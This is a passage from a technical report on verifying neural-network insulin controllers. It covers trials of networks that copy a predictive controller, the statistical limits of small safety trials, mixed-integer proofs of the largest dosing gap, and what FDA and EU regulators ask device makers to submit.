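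Missed seizures and false alarms per 24 hours matter more to a patient than accuracy on single samples. A detector that classifies consecutive four-second segments makes 21,600 decisions a day. If 1% of them were false alarms, the wearer would get 216 a day unless the software combined several decisions before sounding an alarm. Proofs about single samples do not limit the number of false alarms per day.

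Silva and colleagues describe heart monitors that keep training on the device, so the network can learn what is normal for the wearer. But each update needs its own proof before the monitor uses the new weights.

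## Trials in people of neural-network insulin controllers

The two neural networks that have controlled insulin in randomised trials finished training before the trials began, so they could have been verified beforehand, but apparently nobody did this. Both networks copied an older controller, and the case for their safety rested on how closely they matched it, on supervision, and on careful selection of participants.

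Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven. A neural network set the insulin dose in two of them, which covered 21 adults and about 53 days of use.

### Training a network to copy a controller

The original is a model predictive controller (MPC) from the University of Virginia. Like Dutta and colleagues' controller, it plans a series of doses every five minutes and delivers only the first, but it forecasts glucose with equations instead of neural networks. Each forecast starts from an estimate of the patient's state, based on recent glucose readings and doses.

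*Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (Castillo, Pryor and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty that the original controller minimises. This penalty increases as forecast glucose moves away from 120 mg/dL, with an extra increase below 70, and as more insulin is used. A forecast below 70 is therefore penalised but not forbidden, so even the original controller gives no guarantee against hypoglycaemia. The weights in the penalty change with the patient's state, so the controller doses more aggressively when glucose is climbing fast and more cautiously when a lot of insulin is still acting.

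Each calculation is an optimisation with 48 variables and 120 constraints. The usual solvers would need at least 110 kilobytes of working memory, which is a lot for a chip inside a pump, and the number of steps they take varies from one calculation to the next. But the controller always gives the same dose for the same state, so a network can learn which dose goes with each state. The Virginia team ran the controller on 100 virtual patients for a total of 4.5 million simulated days and recorded about 1.3 billion state-dose pairs.

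Common states dominate such a collection of state-dose pairs, and a network trained on all of it does worse in rare states. Castillo and colleagues therefore kept a new pair only if its state or dose differed enough from those of every pair already kept. This left a larger share of examples where a small change in state changes the dose a lot. The filtering made the network about four times as accurate and its errors more even across glucose levels.

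Castillo and colleagues also argue that such a dataset can become complete, because new simulations eventually stop supplying new states. At the coarsest setting, the filter rejected 98% of the states from the last 50 simulations. At the finest, it rejected 76%, so nearly a quarter were still new. They suggest that the datasets "may offer a formal certification" of the quality of the training data. Certifying the data would still not certify the network, which can make errors on inputs that fall between the training examples.

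The solver also keeps every planned insulin rate between zero and one unit a minute. A network learns such limits only from examples and may break them unless separate code clips its output.

### Fifteen adults in a hotel

Boris Kovatchev's group at the University of Virginia ran the first trial with the FDA's permission and published it in 2024. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes spent 18 hours on the network, called the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP), and 18 hours on the original controller, in random order and with the same meals and activities.

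| | NAP | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Mean glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

The difference in time below range is about one minute per session. The shorter computing time makes no difference to a patient who needs one dose every five minutes, but it matters to the pump's designer, as does the lower memory use.

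The protocol relied on human supervision to catch bad doses. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the registry entry NCT05876273, the sessions took place under supervision in a hotel. All the participants already used a commercial automated system, and the investigators used a week of their data to set up the algorithms. They excluded pregnant women and anyone who, in the previous year, had had ketoacidosis or a seizure or blackout from low glucose. The copy on trials.co lists no data monitoring committee, the outside group that can stop a trial for safety.

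The investigators planned to analyse whether NAP was no worse than the original, but the trial was too small for a formal test. NAP did meet their preset criteria for differences in time in, above and below range.

The closest thing to verification was a comparison of doses. Both algorithms ran in the background on identical inputs, and the average absolute difference between their insulin rates was 0.031 units an hour, or 0.0026 units per five-minute dose. That is negligible, but a safety argument needs the largest difference, which the average doesn't show. An 18-hour session contains 216 doses, and one person's average would be the same if 215 doses matched exactly and one was 0.56 units too large.

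### A smaller copy, for a week at home

AIDANET (Automated Insulin Delivery as Adaptive NETwork), another Virginia system, is designed to work without meal announcements. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), Pryor and co-workers tested a version whose network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. Six adults used it for a week in daily life and spent another week on their usual care.

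Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. Time below range was 1.6% with AIDANET (about 23 minutes a day) and 0.9% with usual care (about 13 minutes a day), both well under the 4% limit in the consensus targets. With six people, the differences could easily be due to chance.

People again stood by in case the network failed. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* describes a hotel stay with unannounced meals and exercise, followed by the week at home under remote monitoring. Each participant needed a companion who lived with them or within about 30 minutes and knew what to do in severe hypoglycaemia. The entry lists eight participants, two more than the paper reports.

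Rodrigues and colleagues summarise a retrospective comparison with the original algorithm. Of the network's small automatic doses, 99% were within 0.0317 units of the original's, and there was no deviation when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. At one dose every five minutes, a week has 2,016 doses, so the remaining 1% is about 20 doses per person per week. The summary doesn't report how far off those 20 were, which a clinician would want to know.

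The agreement below 70 mg/dL is reassuring, but it doesn't cover the doses that cause a low. Insulin acts slowly, so those doses come earlier, while glucose is still normal or high. Small errors can also add up. If every dose for four hours were 0.0317 units too large, the excess would be 1.5 units, enough to lower glucose by about 49 mg/dL at the average correction setting in Ibrahim and colleagues' group. Errors all in the same direction are unlikely, and the controller would cut later doses as glucose fell, but the comparison doesn't rule out such errors or a resulting low.

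### Networks that detect meals or stop the pump

The University of Virginia described NAP as the first trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas in which a trained network delivered insulin automatically. That claim depends on "automatically", because an earlier trial had used a network to recommend doses. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised crossover trial at Oregon Health & Science University with 15 adults, 13 of whom completed it. Rodrigues and colleagues' review omits this trial, so its list may be missing others.

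The Oregon network takes 32 features computed from the past two hours of glucose and insulin, such as the average and the rate of change. Three shared layers of 512, 32 and 16 neurons lead to two branches, one that estimates the probability of a meal and one that sorts its size into five classes. If the probability exceeds 0.86, a phone app suggests a dose of at most 75% of what the meal would normally require. The suggestion shrinks by one percentage point for each minute the user delays. For a meal with 30 grams of carbohydrate, a person who takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams and responds immediately would get 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 units.

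The network detected 20 of 24 meals (95% confidence interval for the detection rate, 63% to 95%), on average 26 minutes after the person began to eat. Time above range was 10.8 percentage points lower than with a controller that was given no information about the meal, and time below range did not differ significantly.

There were also four false detections. One came after a participant took sugar to treat low glucose, when extra insulin is especially dangerous. Falsely detecting a 50-gram meal would lead the system to suggest 3.75 units, enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL at the setting used above. None of the four led to low glucose, and the participant or an investigator had to confirm every dose. They adjusted over half of the suggestions for real meals, nearly always upwards. The proposed next step is a larger study without confirmation, which would remove the main safeguard.

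A verifier could usefully check that the network's meal probability never exceeds 0.86 when glucose has been flat or falling for two hours. This check covers a single decision and needs no model of the patient. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues report no such check. They did test the network on simulated patients, where its detection rate was close to that in the trial.

The same system contains a second, recurrent network that predicts low glucose and stops the pump. Peter Jacobs and co-workers used a network of this type in a later trial of two controllers that respond to exercise. Over 76 hours, time below range was 0.96% with one controller and 1.30% with the other. A network that can only withhold insulin can't cause an overdose, whatever its weights. Its worst error is stopping insulin for too long, which a time limit in ordinary code can prevent.

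### What a week without an accident can rule out

Neither the NAP trial nor the AIDANET trial had a serious adverse event. If such events happen at a constant rate r per day, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−rT). The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 3.0/T.

For AIDANET, T is 6 × 7 = 42 person-days, so the limit is 3.0 / 42, or about 7 events per 100 person-days, which is about 26 a year for each user. For NAP, T is 11 person-days, so the limit is 27 events per 100 person-days.

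For comparison, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports 1.82 cases of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 patient-years on a commercial automated system. That group had 129 people for six months, so the rate probably reflects a single case and is uncertain. Still, AIDANET's upper limit is about 1,400 times higher. Its trial could have had equally good safety results even if the network caused severe hypoglycaemia hundreds of times as often as existing devices.

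A trial with no events would need 165 patient-years, or about 8,600 people for a week each, to bring the upper limit down to 1.82 per 100 patient-years. In a study now recruiting, listed by TrialX, participants use AIDANET at home for two four-week phases. Even with 56 days of use per person, a trial would need over 1,000 people to reach that limit.

These calculations treat the network as if it had no history. If it doses almost exactly like the original, the original's longer record in people also counts as evidence. The size of the gap between their doses is therefore the most important number in the argument, and a solver can, in principle, compute it for every state at once.

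### Proving the largest gap

The toy dosing network from the first section gives exactly the same doses as a very small predictive controller. Suppose the ideal dose at glucose g is 0.02g − 2 units, and the controller chooses the dose u between 0 and 2 that minimises (u − (0.02g − 2))². The best u is the ideal dose if it lies between the limits, and otherwise the nearer limit. The network's formula, ReLU(0.02g − 2) − ReLU(0.02g − 4), gives the same result.

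Training rarely finds the exact weights. Suppose it produces

copy = ReLU(0.02g − 2) − ReLU(0.019g − 3.8).

The copy and the original order the same dose at glucose readings up to 200 mg/dL, including all those below 70. Above 200, the original stays at 2 units while the copy orders 1.8 + 0.001g units, where g is the reading in mg/dL. If 1% of the readings in a test are above 250, then 99% of the copy's doses are within 0.05 units of the original's. The largest gap is 0.2 units, at 400 mg/dL, a reading that the test may never have included.

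To find that gap, a solver needs the controller's choice written as constraints. At the best dose,

u = 0.02g − 2 + p − q,

where p is the push from the lower limit and q the push from the upper one, both zero or more. The push p can be positive only if u = 0, and q only if u = 2. Each of these is an either-or condition, like a ReLU that is on or off, so one binary variable handles each. For the lower limit, the constraints are p ≤ M·b and u ≤ M(1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1. The solver then maximises the difference between the copy and u.

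Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, do this for any predictive controller with a linear model, linear constraints and a quadratic cost with fixed weights. They tested it on a controller for an electrical power converter. The neural-network copy had two layers of 50 neurons, and its output differed from the original's by at most 0.073, on a control signal that runs from 0 to 1. They had designed the original to tolerate any error up to 0.1, so the copy inherits its guarantee of stability. For a simpler copy, the largest difference was 0.24. It occurred close to the edge of the permitted voltage range, where tests with typical inputs would be least likely to find it.

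The worst-case computing time now grows exponentially with the number of constraints in the original as well as the number of neurons. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) addresses this by tightening the bounds on each neuron.

### What a proof about the insulin network would need

The 11-kilobyte insulin network is small enough for existing tools to verify. At 32 bits per weight, it has fewer than 3,000 weights. Each collision-avoidance network in the verification contests has about 13,000, and the best tools settle each problem on them within two minutes. At 8 bits per weight, the insulin network could have 11,000 weights, which is still comparable to the collision-avoidance networks. The network that Castillo and colleagues describe is larger, at 41 kilobytes and 384 neurons, but it takes only about eight inputs,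 such as estimated glucose, its rate of change and the insulin still acting.

A verifier with access to the weights could therefore try to prove properties of the network alone. One is that the network never orders insulin when glucose is below 70. Another is that increasing the amount of active insulin never raises the dose, which requires comparing two copies of the network.

The gap to the original controller is harder to bound. The controller's 120 constraints would add at most 120 binary variables, which may be manageable. The changing weights in the cost function are a bigger problem because they multiply other unknowns, and a mixed-integer linear program can't contain such products. An engineer could split the range of active insulin into narrow bands and bound the weights within each, though the result would be looser. This would require the exact formulas for the weights, and Castillo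 and colleagues describe only how the weights behave.

It is also unclear whether the small network replaced a predictive controller or a larger network. Rodrigues and colleagues write that it replaces a predictive controller, but the trial's title calls it a "smaller network version", which suggests that the 3,500-kilobyte program was itself a network. If so, that network could have up to 875,000 weights, probably too many for an exact comparison. A proof would also have to cover the differences between the two networks and between the large network and the controller.

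Someone must also choose which states to cover. Otherwise, the largest gap might occur at a combination of inputs that no human body produces, like the zigzag glucose history in Kushner and colleagues' first counterexample.

Finally, the proof needs a limit to compare the gap with. Schwan and colleagues had one because their original came with a proved tolerance. The insulin controller has no such tolerance, but a clinician could set a limit. For example, if the copy may lower glucose by at most 10 mg/dL more than the original over four hours of dosing, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 32 mg/dL, the copy must give less than 0.31 units more than the original. Spread over 48 doses, that is 0.0065 units per dose, about a fifth of the 0.0317 units that covers 99% of AIDANET's doses. The limit would have to be lower for someone more sensitive to insulin.

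### Controllers with no original

A network can be checked by comparing it with an original controller only while it is a copy of that controller. BiotechHunter's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET* describes another AIDANET function, bolus priming, which recognises meals and gives a quick first dose. In a trial listed in TrialX's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, the priming comes from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error towards a better score. Participants use AIDANET at home for a week and then spend three days in a hotel. UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* describes a longer study of about nine weeks, with most visits by telephone.

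The learned priming doses were not designed to match an older algorithm, so a difference from one is not an error. Kovatchev also hopes that future networks will learn from their wearers, which would make them differ from the original by design. For such systems, engineers would have to state the safety requirement directly, for example that the priming doses in any two hours never exceed a set amount unless glucose has risen. A verifier could check the network against such a rule, or a few lines of ordinary code could enforce it.

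## What evidence device makers gave regulators

There is no publicly known case of a medical device reaching the market on the basis of a proof about its neural network. Such cases could exist, because makers' full submissions are confidential and the public summaries leave out most of the technical evidence. Checking even the summaries would be a large job, since the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to a Congressional Research Service brief of June 2026 quoted by IntuitionLabs, a software vendor.

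Device makers usually give regulators test results as evidence. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA wrote that evaluation of device software "traditionally relied on extensive testing across a representative sample of device inputs and outputs". The agency doubts this will work for generative devices, which may have too many possible inputs and outputs to sample. Even a small glucose predictor has too many possible inputs to test them all.

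### Four kinds of submission

A maker's route to the US market depends on the risk of the device and on whether a similar one is already on sale.

| Submission | When it applies | What the maker has to show | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | A similar device is legally on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the older one | Usually a summary by the maker |
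| De Novo request | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | Stated controls are enough to make this type of device safe and effective | The FDA's decision summary and order |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective | The FDA's summary of the safety and effectiveness data |
| Investigational exemption | Someone wants to test an unapproved device in people | Earlier evidence justifies the risk | Little beyond the trial's registry entry |

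The 510(k) route gives makers little reason to offer a proof. The maker compares the new device with an older one, called the predicate, and if the predicate reached the market on test results, similar results will normally be enough for the new device. The new device must also not raise "different questions" of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA decided that a network-based insulin controller raised different questions from the formula-based ones now on sale, the maker would need another route. The agency could then include a requirement for the network in the rule for the new device type, as it included special controls after Tandem's application for Control-IQ.

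A proof would probably help most in an application for an investigational exemption, because the device has little or no record of use in people by then. Outsiders would also be least likely to hear of a proof submitted at that stage.

Public evidence on two classifiers illustrates what makers typically submit. The maker of BriefCase, the tool that flags collapsed lungs, reported its sensitivity and specificity on 619 X-rays. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and reports a result without a specialist, went through the FDA's De Novo pathway in 2018. Its main evidence was a study of 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The software correctly classified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of the others. These figures measure accuracy across a population, which a robustness proof about individual photographs could not establish.

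Insulin systems on the market probably had no neural network to verify. The Medtronic 670G used a classical feedback formula, and the University of Virginia described its 2024 trial of an automatic neural controller as the first, which implies that earlier commercial systems did not use one.

### What "verified" means in a submission

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust a treatment in response. Examples include insulin systems, ventilators that adjust oxygen, machines that adjust an anaesthetic and pumps that adjust blood-pressure drugs.

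In this guidance, verification means showing that a device meets its specifications, and validation means showing that those specifications meet users' needs. Evidence for either can come from bench tests, computer models, animal studies or trials in people. A maker could run the toy dosing network on 1,000 glucose readings, find no dose above 2 units and truthfully report that the algorithm is verified. The word "verified" in a public summary therefore does not imply a mathematical proof.

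The FDA recommends verifying the device's response in normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions, across the range of patients and settings. It also recommends basing the ranges of patient variability on the worst clinical conditions expected, using sources such as the medical literature. A closed-loop proof needs these ranges as assumptions, so a maker who follows this advice has already done part of the work of writing a property to prove.

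The guidance does not cover machine learning. The FDA recommends that makers who use machine learning discuss their design and test plan with the agency through a Q-Submission, a procedure for getting feedback before filing. The FDA could therefore have requested a proof, or a maker could have offered one, in private correspondence.

### Insulin algorithms as equations

The FDA's 2012 guidance on artificial pancreas systems predates the neural controllers. For a trial application, the agency recommends that the sponsor write the algorithm in symbolic form, state the purpose of each equation and define every symbol. The sponsor should also list the value of each fixed parameter and the typical, smallest and largest values of each adjustable one.

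A classical feedback formula is easy to explain because it has a few terms, each with a purpose. The small AIDANET network could also be written out as equations, but nobody could state the purpose of each neuron's equation. A proved property would partly make up for this by describing what the equations do together, such as never ordering insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL.

A network that keeps learning from its wearer fits even worse, because each weight becomes an adjustable parameter that needs a range. De Farias and Bessa limit the overall size of their controller's weights, which is a kind of range.

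For adjustable parameters, the FDA wants an analysis showing that no combination leads to unsafe dosing. It suggests combining the smallest, largest and typical value of each. That makes 3^5 = 243 combinations for five parameters and 59,049 for ten.

Three values can miss the dangerous one. Suppose a user can set a parameter s anywhere from 0 to 10, with a typical value of 4, and a network adds

extra dose = ReLU(s − 6) − 2 · ReLU(s − 8).

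The extra dose is zero when s is 0, 4 or 10, so the analysis finds nothing. It is 2 units when s is 8, which a verifier that treats s as an input would find immediately. The FDA recommends looking at combinations across the entire range for a marketing application, which is closer to what a verifier does, though the agency doesn't mention verifiers. Some parameters, such as a correction factor that multiplies the glucose reading, would be harder to include because the constraints would no longer be linear.

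The agency also recommends that sponsors report any hard dose limits in the software and how often the system recommends a dose. Reading the two together would have exposed the flaw in the toy network, whose doses accumulate.

The FDA recommends some tests for hazards that no proof about a network can cover. Insulin can crystallise in the tube when the pump stops, so the agency recommends testing for blockages over twice the longest pause the system allows. A network could satisfy a property requiring it to stop insulin whenever glucose is below 70 mg/dL and still depend on the tube staying clear. The agency also recommends measuring how accurately the pump delivers very small doses, since a proof covers the dose the network orders, not the one that reaches the patient.

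A trial sponsor without access to the algorithm may explain why instead of supplying it. An outside researcher could not run a verifier without the weights either.

### The simulator as a precedent

The FDA already accepts results from the UVA-Padova simulator in place of animal trials, and those results depend entirely on a mathematical model of the patient. This is the closest precedent for a closed-loop proof, since both rely on equations to support conclusions about people.

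In the 2012 guidance, the FDA calls simulation a reasonable nonclinical tool that can support starting or expanding trials in people. It recommends submitting the model for review before relying on it. At a minimum, the model should include:

- the variation in glucose metabolism between people
- the performance of the sensor and the pump
- how the body absorbs and clears insulin
- the movement of glucose between the blood and the fluid under the skin, where the sensor sits

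The published proofs for insulin controllers would not easily satisfy this list. Chen and colleagues' proof leaves out variation between people, and Singh and colleagues' theorem leaves out the delay in absorbing insulin from under the skin.

By 2023 the FDA had gone further for closed-loop devices in general, describing testing in a fully simulated environment as a possible alternative or supplement to animal studies, clinical studies or both. It recommends that makers who take this route establish the model's credibility, for instance by comparing its predictions with data not used to build it and by working out how uncertainty in each part affects the overall result.

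The agency also expects the model used to design a controller to be generally simpler than the one used to evaluate it. Dutta and colleagues fall short of this because they trained the controller and some of the simulated patients on the same records. Singh and colleagues did better, using a simple model for the theorem and a more detailed one for simulation. A simple model suits the theorem because proofs become much harder as the patient model gains detail.

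The precedent shows that relying on a patient model does not necessarily disqualify a proof. Simulations are easier to review, however. The FDA recommends including every glucose trace in an appendix, where a clinician can look for anything odd, while a solver's verdict of "proved" gives a reviewer nothing comparable to examine.

Many developers can also use the same reviewed simulator, whereas each of the insulin proofs uses its own patient model and assumptions about meals. An agreed patient model with agreed ranges, simple enough for a verifier to handle, would probably help closed-loop proofs more than a faster solver would.

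### Where a proof could go in the file

In the 2023 guidance, the FDA accepts that mathematical analysis can sometimes support a submission by evaluating a device's performance, stability and robustness. Its example is the gain margin and phase margin of a linear system. The gain margin is how much more strongly the controller could react before the system started to oscillate out of control, and the phase margin is a similar allowance for delay.

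A proof about a network is an analytical method in this sense, although the guidance doesn't name it. The FDA recommends that makers describe four things about any such method. Applied to Sirman and colleagues' vancomycin proof, which is research and not part of a submission, they look like this:

| What to describe | The vancomycin proof |
|---|---|
| The method and why it suits the process | A solver checks one dose, and induction extends the result to any number. This suits a drug whose level rises to one peak and then falls. |
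| How it applies to this device | The proof assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections. |
| Its limits in predicting clinical performance | The proof uses one fixed volume for the body, trusts the measured drug level and doesn't cover whether the infection clears. |
| How safety features make up for those limits | The device could measure the drug level before each dose and refuse inputs outside the proved ranges. |

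The second row would probably get a submission for this drug rejected. The last row shows how the format can help engineers. Once a proof's limits are written down, they can often add a simple check for each one.

### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver fluids and drugs into the body. From years of injury reports and recalls, the FDA concluded that better verification and validation of pump designs could have prevented many of the injuries. Its 2014 guidance recommends that makers organise a pump's 510(k) submission as a safety assurance case. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the aim is to show how design elements connect to the safety measures that reduce risk.

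The format has three elements: a claim about the system, evidence that supports it, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. The FDA allows deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative arguments, and lists analysis, test data and expert opinion among the kinds of evidence. A proof fits this format without any change.

For the toy network, the claim could be that no sensor reading from 40 to 400 mg/dL leads to a dose above 2 units, with the solver's result as evidence. The argument then has to cover several things that the solver did not check:

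- No reading outside 40 to 400 can reach the network.
- The pump runs the same weights that the solver examined.
- Rounding in the pump's processor can't push a dose over the limit.
- The solver itself made no error.

The claim also has to connect to a hazard. The FDA lists infusion delivery errors, which include giving too much, as a pump hazard. A limit on single doses doesn't remove that hazard, so the case would need another claim about the total dose. The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete, and no verifier can establish that.

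The research assurance case by Bagheri and colleagues follows the same general scheme, but it was not a submission.

### Formal checks on ordinary software

In its guidance on infusion pumps, the FDA recommends static analysis of all the software, which means examining the code without running it. Some tools only search for suspicious patterns, while others can prove that a certain kind of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, never occurs. The FDA doesn't specify which kind to use.

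Researchers have gone further with conventional pump software. Engineers from the FDA and the University of Pennsylvania worked on a model of a generic painkiller pump and checked safety requirements with a model checker. Venugopalan and colleagues' proofs in *GlucOS* cover the code that limits insulin doses. In both cases, a person can read the program to see the behaviour being checked.

A neural network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights. Two of Kushner and colleagues' glucose predictors, M2 and M3, have the same layout and differ only in their weights. The same code could run both, and a static analysis of that code would give identical results, even though M2 can forecast a rise in glucose after extra insulin, which M3 provably cannot do.

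The FDA's recommendations for known bugs raise the same difficulty. For each unresolved anomaly, the FDA asks the maker to give its location in the code, describe a fix, search for other instances and explain why it could not cause harm. A counterexample such as M2's forecast for the patient at 43 mg/dL has no location in the code. The fix is to retrain, which may remove that counterexample and create another. However, a verifier can search for other instances better than a person can, because it can cover a whole region of inputs.

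For pumps that recommend doses, the agency also asks makers to show that the calculations are correct. What counts as correct is clear for a formula that a doctor has approved. For a network, it has to be defined against a reference, such as the original controller that the network copies.

### AI guidance and planned updates

As far as is known, the FDA has not finished its general guidance on AI devices. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft from January 2025 that covers a device's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. The draft deals with data, risk, the user interface and the documents to submit.

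The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software was still a draft when Chen (2026) reviewed it in May 2026 in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*. The FDA had put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The B-list holds documents the agency intends to publish as resources permit, while the A-list holds its priorities, according to the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

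The FDA has finalised one part of its policy on AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers updates that a device maker plans in advance. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission each time.

Updates may be the most natural place to use proofs. Retraining changes a network's weights, so earlier test results no longer describe it exactly. The maker could repeat a proof automatically before each release and reject any update that failed. For the vancomycin network, only the solver's check would need repeating, and a predictor that obeys M3's sign rule needs no solver. An update could satisfy the property and still be worse for patients, so the plan would also need clinical tests.

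### Europe and the standard on formal methods

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies review the files of all but the lowest-risk devices. Makers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out much diagnostic software. A proof in a European file would therefore be even harder to find than one in an American file.

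The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust. These systems include medical devices that need a notified body's review, although lawmakers have since been revising when and how the duties apply. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness but doesn't require a proof.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is an international standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. It is a general AI standard, not a medical one, but device makers who follow it gain a recognised way to describe this work.

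The standard has limited value because it addresses robustness, which doesn't stop insulin doses from adding up and, for images, usually doesn't cover a change of scanner. The FDA recommends that pump makers explain why any standard they cite is appropriate for their device, and a maker who relied on this one would have to address those limits.

### Why makers don't offer proofs

The simplest explanation for the lack of proofs about neural networks, and a strong one, is that the FDA does not ask for them. Its guidance on artificial pancreas systems, infusion pumps and closed-loop devices recommends tests, simulations and documents, but not proofs. A maker who offered a proof anyway would have to explain the method to reviewers who might have no precedent for judging it. Makers can still try, since FDA guidance is not binding. The agency says its artificial pancreas team responds to preliminary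 questions about study plans within two weeks.

Another explanation is that a proof adds little to a clinical trial. This is convincing for image classifiers, because their main risks are missed disease and poor performance on new patients or scanners, and a robustness proof addresses neither. It is much less convincing for insulin dosing, because a small trial might never include a rare combination of readings that makes a network order an overdose. A solver can search for such combinations directly.

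Missing specifications make closed-loop properties hard to verify, because the FDA's rule for insulin controllers sets no numerical limits. The simplest properties, such as a maximum dose or a rule to stop insulin when glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, are easy to specify, so missing specifications are a weak reason not to verify them. But ordinary code can enforce those limits with less effort than a proof would take.

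The cost of verification depends on the network. Exact verifiers often cannot handle large image classifiers, however much is spent on computing. They can handle the small insulin networks, and the computing would cost little compared with a clinical trial. Most of the money would go to the labour of agreeing on properties, justifying the input ranges and documenting the tools.

Most authorised AI devices analyse medical images, where proofs are weakest. Insulin controllers would benefit more from proofs, but the commercial ones have apparently relied on formulas rather than neural networks. The first maker to seek approval for a neural insulin controller will have a network small enough to verify, and the hazard will be serious enough to justify the effort.
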